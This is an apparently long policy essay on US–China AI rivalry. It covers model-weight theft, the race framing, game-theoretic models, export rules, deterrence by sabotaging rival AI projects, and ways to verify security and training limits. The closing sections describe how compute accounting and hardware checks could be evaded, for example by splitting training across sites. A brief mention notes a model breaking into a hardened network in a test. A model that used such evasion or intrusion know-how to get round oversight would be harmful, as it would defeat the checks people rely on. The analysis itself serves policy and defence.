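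The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and historians commonly estimate that its spies saved it a year or two. Soviet scientists still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights needs chips to run it but can skip almost everything else.

There is no public evidence that China closed the present gap by stealing model weights. The best-documented theft of American AI technology to benefit a Chinese company did not involve weights, and a court could not establish that the Chinese state took part.

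Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan, to train large AI models. He also applied to a Chinese government programme for recruiting talent.

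Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets and with economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven for each crime. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had acted for the benefit of China. But The Wire China reported that prosecutors had offered no evidence that he passed the secrets to anyone.

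On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, each of which carried up to 15 years in prison. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to 10 years, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than one year. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), though Business Today gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

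The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reasonably concludes that prosecutors proved a theft without proving a state's involvement. Defenders of the race framing could answer that the difference matters less in China, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services on request. If Ding's company, Zhisuan, had succeeded, Beijing could have obtained whatever it wanted from it. That is a fair reason to worry about the theft, but it also means that looking for foreign agents isn't enough. On the court's findings, Ding was an employee pursuing a business plan, so a company that watched for unusual uploads by anyone would have had a better chance of catching him early than one that looked only for links to a foreign government.

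The case had become a standard example in arguments for stronger national protection, including Arnold's and Aschenbrenner's. It still supports those arguments, because Google lost valuable secrets. But it supports protection against insiders more than against spies, and RAND would expect a developer at SL3 to have protection against insiders.

### Whether caution hands the win to the rival

The fourth claim has the largest effect on policy. Senator Ted Cruz has said the way to beat China is to outrace it in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI widely. He said moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want.

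The effect of security measures on an American lead depends on how much they slow research. Aschenbrenner gives the example of measures that slow American companies by 10%. The companies would then lose a little over a month of progress each year, so a six-month lead would last five years if Chinese companies kept up the pace that American ones would otherwise have had. Under the same assumption, a standard that halved the speed of American research would erase that lead in one year. Background checks and limits on outgoing data are closer to the 10% case, while moving all development to isolated networks before the tools are ready could be closer to halving the speed, at least for a while.

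The claim also assumes that China would keep going at full speed. China already requires registration and testing, which in Sheehan's view haven't slowed its companies much. Researchers there were publishing about 60% more papers a month on the safety of frontier models in April 2026 than in June 2025. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers published any safety results alongside a new model in the past year. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, takes both figures from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The figures suggest that Chinese companies wouldn't match an American standard voluntarily, though the government could probably require them to.

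Thorbecke also thinks American companies feel more pressure from one another than from China. If she is right, much of what is called a race with China is competition between companies in California. An American company that delays a model by a month may lose customers to another American company well before any Chinese one catches up. As Aschenbrenner argued, a national standard could remove that pressure. Some in the industry seem to want something similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies had agreed on a shared level of safety.

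### False and harmful are separate charges

Whether the race framing is false is a separate question from whether it is harmful, though critics often argue that it is both, as if one followed from the other. A true description can still do harm if it makes people reckless. An American company that hugely overestimated Chinese spying might take useful precautions as a result, such as guarding its model weights very well.

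Transformer documents who has benefited from the race framing. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if Congress restricted technologies such as facial recognition. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and cites it to support requests as varied as new data centres and looser copyright rules.

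This is good evidence that companies have exaggerated, but it doesn't show that the race is imaginary, because companies can also profit from a real threat. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also supported several of the groups that promoted chip controls under Biden, so few people in this debate are entirely disinterested. The figures on Chinese priorities and spending weaken the framing much more than the history of lobbying does.

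The argument that the race framing does harm rests mostly on how each government reacts to the other. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University applies the security dilemma, an old idea from international relations. A state arms itself out of fear, its rival takes this as a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe. Xiao thinks AI makes this worse because outsiders can't easily tell what a system is for or how dangerous it is. Arbel and Tokson add that belief in a race can create one, since each side takes the other's spending as evidence that it is racing. On this view, the framing may have been false in 2017 and may be partly true now because so many people believed it.

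Xiao blames this shift mostly on Washington and overlooks China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American alarm dates from that plan, so the suspicion began on both sides.

Some critics fear that the rivalry could lead to a military attack, which would be much worse than the expense. If each government believes that the first to build AGI will dominate the other permanently, the one that is behind may prefer to attack before it is too late. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* raises the possibility of strikes on data centres, or a Chinese move against Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made. There is no sign that either government is planning this. But it would be a rational response for a leader who believed that the first to build AGI would dominate permanently, which is a reason not to make that claim carelessly.

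### What the framing does to security

Fear of China has helped security in some ways. It is the main reason anyone has written a standard as demanding as SL5, because few people would plan for an attack with a billion-dollar budget if they were worried only about criminals. According to The Next Web, the White House has also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after accusing China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. That intelligence would help the companies respond to the threat.

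But money and attention have gone to other things first. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but that money is for military AI rather than for guarding private companies' model weights. As of December 2026, there is still no federal rule on how developers must guard their own copies of the weights.

In at least one case, people used the race framing to oppose a bill that would have required AI developers to guard against hackers, including China's. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Most of the argument concerned the bill's safety tests, but the bill would also have required developers to protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient and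 well-funded attackers such as state hackers. Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky, so the argument about China may not have decided the matter. SB 53, which California passed a year later, does not mention such attackers.

The framing also makes it harder to share information about threats. In *Beyond the AI Race: Reframing U.S.-China Relations in an Age of Uncertainty*, an essay on Tsinghua University's website, Xiao writes that sharing becomes politically sensitive when people see AI as a contest to win. In the United States, for example, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" when he appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for more cooperation. In China, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned before the September talks that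 safety discussions could be another attempt to contain the country. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the first line of the White House plan had made life very hard for Chinese people who wanted safety rules.

Talk of a race also makes a shared danger look like one side's loss. If a Chinese developer's best model leaked, criminals could use it against American hospitals, yet an American who thought in terms of a race might welcome the leak because China had lost something valuable. The same reasoning discourages advice that would help the weakest developer improve, even though that improvement did the most to reduce everyone's risk in the six-company example.

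### The chip rule of November 2026

A few days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US government made it much harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips in other countries. Controls already stopped most exports of these chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and the rule took effect on the 19th, the day of the meeting.

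Suppliers now need a US licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre that gives companies based in China significant computing power. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think smuggling to China is more likely. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file reports.

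"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. One of Nvidia's H200 chips counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 chips. That is too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but enough for about 95 eight-chip servers, each of which can run a model with a trillion weights. The rule therefore limits how much a Chinese company can train abroad and would stop it from running thousands of copies of a stolen model there, but not from running one on a smaller scale.

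The rule may also make theft more attractive, because a company that can't rent enough chips to train its own frontier model gains more from copying somebody else's. Export controls often have this side effect. It doesn't make the rule a mistake, but it is a reason to improve the protection of weights at the same time. Instead, the same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nobody had ever enforced that category, so the repeal removed little practical protection. But race thinking had led the government to write a detailed new control on chips without replacing the old one on weights.

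The effect on relations with China was milder than critics of the framing might have predicted. The Bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing promised "necessary measures" in response. But the summit went ahead, with a hug at the airport. Afterwards, China's government announced that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI, according to *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026). That evening, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Competition and contact can evidently coexist, at least while both presidents want them to. It is harder to know what Chinese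 officials decided not to share because of the rule.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Game theory can make the disagreement about racing more precise. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to keep a common security standard or drop it and move faster. The numbers are illustrative. Higher is better, and the American result comes first in each pair.

| | China keeps the standard | China drops it |
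|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps the standard | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| The United States drops it | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China keeps the standard, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by keeping it too and 3 by dropping it. If China drops it, the United States gets 0 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Each country therefore does best by copying the other. The outcome is stable whether both keep the standard or both drop it, but both countries prefer the outcome in which both keep it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a smaller animal alone.

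In a stag hunt, each side needs to be confident that the other will cooperate. Let p be the chance that China keeps the standard. The United States' expected payoff is 4p if it keeps the standard and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it drops it. Keeping it is better only if p is above two-thirds. A government that thought its rival only a little more likely than not to comply would still drop the standard, even though it wanted both to keep it.

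The result changes if the reward for dropping the standard alone rises from 3 to 5. If China keeps the standard, the United States gets 5 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. If China drops it, the United States gets 2 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. The United States therefore does better by dropping the standard whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both end up with 2, though both could have had 4 by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and more confidence in the other side doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will comply still does better by cheating.

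Keeping the standard can become the better option if both countries face the same choice repeatedly and each will drop the standard for good once the other does. Cheating then brings 5 in one round and 2 in every later round. With these numbers, keeping the standard is better as long as each country values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this works only if each can see the other cheat and if there is a next round, which someone who believes that the first to reach AGI wins permanently doesn't expect.

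Babic and Wong think AI competition is a stag hunt because both countries can use the same model at once, while its owner can still shut others out. That doesn't settle the question, because one country may still gain more from having the technology alone. The answer depends on whether a lone defector gets more or less than it would if both complied, and several facts affect this.

A country's incentive to drop a shared security standard depends partly on how much the standard slows its AI development compared with the gap between the two countries. Dropping a measure that delays development by a month a year gains a defector little. The incentive is also weaker if a lead would be short-lived, or if the defector's own poor security could harm it, as when a leaked American model would soon help criminals attack American companies. The evidence on all three factors points to a stag hunt for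 moderate security measures today. It would move towards a prisoner's dilemma if AI began to automate research and a few months became worth much more.

The table also assumes that a country that keeps the standard alone does very badly. That is plausible for a pause in development but not for better security. An American company that guards its weights well keeps its secrets even if Chinese companies guard theirs badly. If a country that keeps the standard alone gets 3 instead of 0 in the original table, keeping it is better whatever the other country does. Neither country then needs an agreement or confidence in its rival. This is roughly Sheehan's argument for acting in parallel, and it fits protection against theft better than most other safety measures.

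Leaders' beliefs can matter as much as the true numbers. An official who hears every day that China will never slow down will put p well below two-thirds. One who hears that the winner takes everything will read the 3 as a 5. Either belief, even if wrong, is enough to make both countries drop a standard they would have been better off keeping.

### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability depends on luck, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster, so a level of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster.

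A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 minus their "enmity", which measures how much they hate losing to that team. At an enmity of 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability, the weaker one can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in capability. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which the weaker team still gains nothing by doing this. That level equals the leader's advantage divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

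| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |

Both sides of the argument about racing can find support here. Halving the lead, as a theft might, makes the leader less careful and raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%. That is Aschenbrenner's reason for guarding American secrets. But doubling the enmity raises it by the same amount. When the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", he was describing an enmity close to 1, the value at which teams take the greatest risks. A campaign for better security that relies on hatred of the rival could cancel its own benefit.

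In the model, extra teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, so can information about the teams' capabilities. The teams are safest when no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included, because a team that knows it is close behind has a reason to take more risks.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has one permanent winner, so it assumes the second claim of the race framing. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, and every gain in safety slows it down. The percentages aren't forecasts, because no government could measure its lead or its enmity on the model's scales.

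The finding about information is still worth taking seriously, because Sheehan and others want the two governments to tell each other more. They mostly want the governments to share how they test and protect AI models, while the finding concerns knowledge of how capable the rival is. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an official who explains why a new AI model needs much stronger protection also reveals something about what it can do.

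## Can rivals share security practice and check each other?

Even a loose arrangement between the United States and China would require each government to want the other's developers to be hard to steal from. A binding one would also require each government to be able to check that they are. Either condition could fail because the two countries spy on each other.

### What a rival's security is worth

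The United States gains if Chinese developers keep criminals out. In the six-company example, everyone became much safer when the careless developer improved. If that developer is in Hangzhou, Americans benefit without paying for the improvement. The same applies to theft by other states. North Korean hackers who can't get into a company in San Francisco may try one in Beijing, and a model stolen there would be just as useful against American banks. China also gains from good security at American companies, perhaps even more, because those companies have the most capable models.

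Better security might also reduce the pressure to rush. A company that expects a rival to steal its newest model within weeks has less reason to spend two months testing it, since the rival will use an untested copy anyway. If American companies mostly feel pressure from one another, as Thorbecke thinks, this effect is small today. It would grow if a lead of a few months became more valuable.

But security that makes a developer harder to steal from also makes it harder for rivals to monitor. American agencies presumably learn about Chinese models partly by breaking into the companies that build them, and officials who lose that access may assume the worst. In a history of early nuclear diplomacy that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

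Spies can also exploit a rival's weak defences in other ways. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Imran Khalid (2026) cites a June TechCrunch report that the NSA was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive hacking. Chinese officials who read that report have good reason to be suspicious of American advice on protecting servers.

Advice can also reveal the adviser's own weaknesses, a risk that Sheehan's sharing test leaves out. General advice is safe enough, since Chinese developers can already read public documents such as RAND's list of attack routes and the SL5 draft. A private exchange would add details that those documents omit and that would also help a thief, such as which alarms turned out to be useless or how a past intruder got in.

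As a rival's defences improve, most of the American gain comes at the lower security levels and most of the intelligence loss at the higher ones. If Chinese developers moved from ordinary corporate security to something like RAND's SL3, most criminals would fail to break in, but the NSA would probably still succeed. At SL5, the NSA might fail as well.

Some measures also hinder theft much more than observation. A cap on outgoing data that delays the theft of a model's weights for days would barely delay a hundred-page report on the model. A government could recommend such a cap to its rival and lose little of its ability to observe the rival's models. Unfortunately, the gap between what criminals and spies can do is narrowing. If anyone with a leaked model can break into a hardened network cheaply, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the British test, then defences strong enough to stop criminals will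 also stop more spies.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal to leave a rival's projects partly exposed is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the training-data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work) could dominate every other state, and that rivals would foresee this and sabotage the project first. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

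Under MAIM, each state watches the other's AI projects, largely through espionage. If one project appears headed for dominance, the other state can secretly sabotage it, then openly attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to seek dominance. The clearest trigger would be AI systems carrying out AI research entirely by themselves. To make the threats less dangerous, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree in advance on how a confrontation would escalate and build large data centres away from cities. AI-assisted inspections could later replace some of the spying.

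All of this requires projects to stay visible and vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise against hardening them too much. But they also want both states to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. To do both, they would aim security at those weaker attackers, and they reject "superpower-proof" security as implausible. Their whole strategy therefore depends on the same gap between security that stops criminals and security that stops spies.

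A government that tolerates foreign spies for the sake of deterrence makes it harder to keep model weights from everyone else. A company can't vet its staff in a way that catches a gang's informer but misses a foreign agent. Access that lets a spy sabotage a model may also let the spy copy it, and a stolen copy can leak from whoever stole it.

The strategy also conflicts with SL5, which aims to stop the operations that MAIM depends on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only credible threat states could make would be a missile attack, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable". This is a serious argument against perfect security, but nobody is close to achieving that.

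Jason Ross Arnold, who wanted near-military protection for the most dangerous models, raised a different objection to the plan in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He doubts that either state could monitor the other well enough to know when to act. Chips and data centres are visible but don't reliably indicate progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials because much of its advance came from better methods. A breakthrough could also happen faster than spies can report it, or they could miss it because they have a dozen companies with many sites to watch. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal from it.

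A state that sees poorly can make two mistakes. It may miss a real bid for dominance, or it may attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud service that needs a lot of chips. The second mistake could be surprisingly common. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival has a forbidden project in 2% of years. Its opponent's spies detect 90% of such projects, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. The chance that an alarm is correct is then:

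(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 16%

About five alarms in six would be false. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, roughly two alarms in three would be correct.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect such a breakthrough to take months or years after AI takes over the research, leaving time to respond. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. They warn that a weaker state such as Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

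This answers the criticism that MAIM creates the danger, but critics also argue that MAIM fails to remove it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that states will respond if a rival is building superintelligence, but argues that the red lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. This kind of deterrence would be safer if states could see more of each other's work openly and relied less on stealing information about it. Inspection is therefore important even to people who expect rivals to threaten each other.

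### Locks, fences and a training centre

Rivals have helped each other with security before. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials had reason to want similar locks on Soviet weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war, but also to keep the designs secret, because a lock reveals something about the weapon it is built into. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is unclear how much the speech contributed. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American weapon designs.

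The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has compared cases like these. According to Hatz's summary of his work, sharing a complex safeguard takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. AI security uses both simple and complex safeguards. A limit on outgoing data is simple enough to explain in a sentence. An isolated network that researchers can still work on is much more complex, and an engineer would probably have to see one running to copy it well.

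American help for Russia went much further. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many sites holding nuclear material were poorly guarded. In November 1993, for example, thieves took highly enriched uranium from the Sevmorput shipyard near Murmansk, as *Radiological and Nuclear Security in A Global Context* (2010) recounts. The United States paid for fences, cameras, alarms and training. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, followed the work for two decades.

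| Year of GAO's review | Progress | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Work under way to protect 192 metric tons of weapons-usable material | Russian secrecy blocked work on several hundred tons more |
| 2003 | New systems helped protect 32% of Russia's weapons-usable material | Many sites gave Americans too little access |
| 2007 | Better security at 62 warhead sites, with 35 more planned | Two sites with vast amounts of material stayed closed |
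| 2020 | Many of the planned upgrades finished before cooperation ended | Little information about the sites since then |

The 2001 review, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, found the new systems less stringent than American ones, though still designed to reduce the risk of theft. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the United States had provided $6.4 billion by 2003 for all its programmes of this kind in the former Soviet Union, including work to destroy submarines, bombers and missiles and to supplement the income of weapons scientists. Another GAO review that year found little reason to expect better access soon. In 2007 GAO reported that the Energy Department counted a building as "secured" after only limited upgrades, even when it planned more.

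Cooperation ended in late 2014, after Russia's first invasion of Ukraine. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reported that Russian sites had by then become better at maintaining their own systems, though concerns remained. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) found that outsiders knew little about the sites' current condition, including whether Russia had kept up the improvements that Americans paid for.

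The Russian case is encouraging because it shows that former enemies can do a great deal of practical work together without full access. But Russia was poor and needed the money, while Chinese developers can pay for their own security. The United States also had no use for Russia's plutonium, but it might want to copy the weights that an American team helped a Chinese company protect.

China's nuclear cooperation with the United States has depended heavily on politics. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces it to the opening between the countries in the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer to the field and eager to learn. In the 1990s, laboratories from both countries worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. The programme stopped after a congressional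 committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

The two governments later resumed work on civilian nuclear security, and in 2016 they opened a training centre for it outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Experts from both countries still met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, in an unofficial dialogue that has run since 2018.

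A training centre suits wary partners because people can learn there without entering either country's sensitive sites. An AI version could let engineers practise guarding a server room that holds model weights of no value. It would teach them practical skills that documents leave out, and it would reveal much less than a visit to a real developer. Accusations of espionage could still close it, as they closed the laboratory programme. The US government is already accusing Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation.

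Unofficial AI contacts have lasted better. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student essay, counts twelve rounds of talks since 2019 between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The essay concedes that no formal route carries such work into either country's standards bodies. Company security teams, who know most about protecting weights, seem to have no comparable meeting. Khalid reports that the agenda for the September 2026 talks included a proposal for laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share threat data. After those talks, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies questioned how well the two countries would use the proposed alert system, and Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for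 AI safety*, named the absence of private companies as another gap.

### The inspector's problem

Rivals can share security advice without proving that anyone follows it, but a binding standard requires proof of compliance. To judge whether a developer could stop a skilled thief, an inspector has to know where every copy of the weights is, who can access it, which alarms protect it and how quickly staff respond. The same information would be useful to a thief. Russia closed its most sensitive nuclear sites to people who had come to help secure them, and an American or Chinese developer would have at least as much reason to keep inspectors out.

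Even a pass-or-fail result can help thieves. If China named a developer that had failed a security inspection, thieves would know which company to target. A statement that five of six developers had passed, even without names, would narrow their search. Governments could agree to report only once every developer had passed, but a long delay would then suggest that at least one had not.

Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar problem, which was how to check material from dismantled warheads without revealing the warheads' design. They developed equipment that would measure the contents of a closed container, compare the result with an agreed threshold and show the inspector only a green or red light. The governments never put the system into use, partly because the host had to be sure that the machine wasn't secretly recording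 and the inspector had to be sure that the host hadn't rigged it.

A green light is harder to design for AI security. The nuclear equipment checked a narrow physical fact, such as whether a container held more than a set amount of plutonium. Whether a company's defences would stop a leading state hacking group is a matter of judgement, and RAND's experts disagreed about it even when they had full descriptions. The answer can also change with the next software update. A light could more easily confirm individual facts, such as whether a cap on outgoing data is switched on.

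### What each method could show

Several methods could tell one government something about security in the other country, but none gives it a full picture.

| Method | What it would show | What it would expose | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited domestic auditors | That someone outside the company has checked its defences | Little abroad except the verdict | Early, with no agreed method for frontier developers |
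| Shared test results | How the defences did against an agreed attack | Weak points, if the results are detailed | No known US–China exchange |
| Agreed third-party inspectors | Whether the defences match their description | Layout, staffing and procedures | Proposed only |
| Hardware proof of location | Where particular chips are, and perhaps which model they run | Little, if both sides trust the hardware | Some parts exist, but not to a standard that states could rely on |
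| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff follow the rules in practice | Whatever the witness knows | Usable soon, but no agreement covers them |

Domestic auditors are the easiest to accept because no foreigner needs access to the facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of both safety and information security, graded by four AI Assurance Levels, with the first as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal. The Decoder describes the first level as roughly today's limited outside testing and the fourth, two levels above the near-term goal, as "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough to support agreements between nations.

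Auditors would find it harder to earn a rival country's trust than to acquire the necessary expertise. American officials would wonder whether a Chinese auditor was free to fail a national champion. Chinese officials could have similar doubts about American auditors, since the auditing institute that Brundage leads has taken donations from employees of leading AI companies. An international body that checks each country's regulators, as Trager and colleagues propose, would help somewhat. Foreign experts could examine how auditors are trained and when they must fail a company, without seeing any company's defences.

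Test results would give more direct evidence. The two governments could agree on a mock attack, run it separately against their own developers and exchange the results. But each would have to trust that the other had run the attack honestly on the real systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines a similar problem in model testing, where the verifier must be sure that the tested model is the one in use. There is also no accepted method for the mock attack. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for the most demanding tests of this kind second among all priorities for value relative to cost, which suggests that the field still lacks them.

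Third-party inspectors could verify more than either of these methods. Scher and Thiergart think physical visits to count chips and install cameras could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Checking security would take more intrusive visits, perhaps by engineers from a country that both sides trust. Inspectors could start with facts that are worth verifying but of little use to a thief, such as whether the company vets staff and keeps the weights in a guarded building. The inspectors would then become targets for spies. The nuclear material convention, the closest precedent, gives foreign inspectors no right to check a country's physical security, so an AI agreement that granted this right would go further.

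Hardware might reduce what inspectors need to see. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by responding to signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the server gets a reply within 2 milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. With further security features, the chip might also confirm which model it was running. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough for such checks to be reliable against well-resourced states.

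Even a perfect chip of this kind could prove only that one copy of a model was in a data centre in Virginia, not that no other copy existed elsewhere. A tamper-resistant module that stored the weights and never released them would come closer. If a model's weights had only ever existed inside such modules, inspectors could count copies by counting modules, and could track weights a little more like plutonium. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked this module eighth in importance among their priorities, but somebody still has to design and build it. It also wouldn't help inspectors count copies of models that developers had already trained and stored in the ordinary way.

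Both countries would have to trust whoever made the hardware used for checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed tracking where exported chips went. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), also lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into chips. As an alternative, it suggests separate devices that both sides have inspected, but the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chips.

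Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would be the simplest methods to introduce, since they need no new technology, but can't say how well they would work against a state determined to hide something. A whistleblower might know that a company had ignored an alarm or stored a forgotten copy, which no chip would reveal. But an employee who described the company's defences directly to a foreign government could go to prison for espionage in either country. A safer programme would send the report to a domestic body and tell the other side only that the body had found and fixed a violation.

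Baker and colleagues also count national intelligence as a way to check compliance, and it is the one both countries already use. With a security standard, American spies who easily get into a Chinese developer learn that it isn't complying, but the better the developer complies, the less they can find out.

### Why limits on training are easier to check

Most research on verification concerns rules about how companies train and use AI models. Governments can partly check compliance from outside because, as Belfield pointed out, training takes enormous data centres that satellites can see. But someone can copy the finished weights in a few hours on equipment that looks like any other server.

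Inspectors can also use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 95% of that time, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needed 5 million chip-hours wouldn't fit into the unexplained time at one such data centre, but it could be split across five. People who study verification therefore worry about advances in training across several sites. Compute accounting can't show whether a thief has copied a model, because copying uses almost no computing.

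Checking limits on training would still require a lot of access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would station inspectors permanently in declared data centres to measure power, heat and network traffic. If they couldn't rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft compares this to the rule that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check large-scale AI development with confidence by using six largely independent methods that back one another up. But they say states determined to cheat could probably get round the hardware-based methods until much more research is done.

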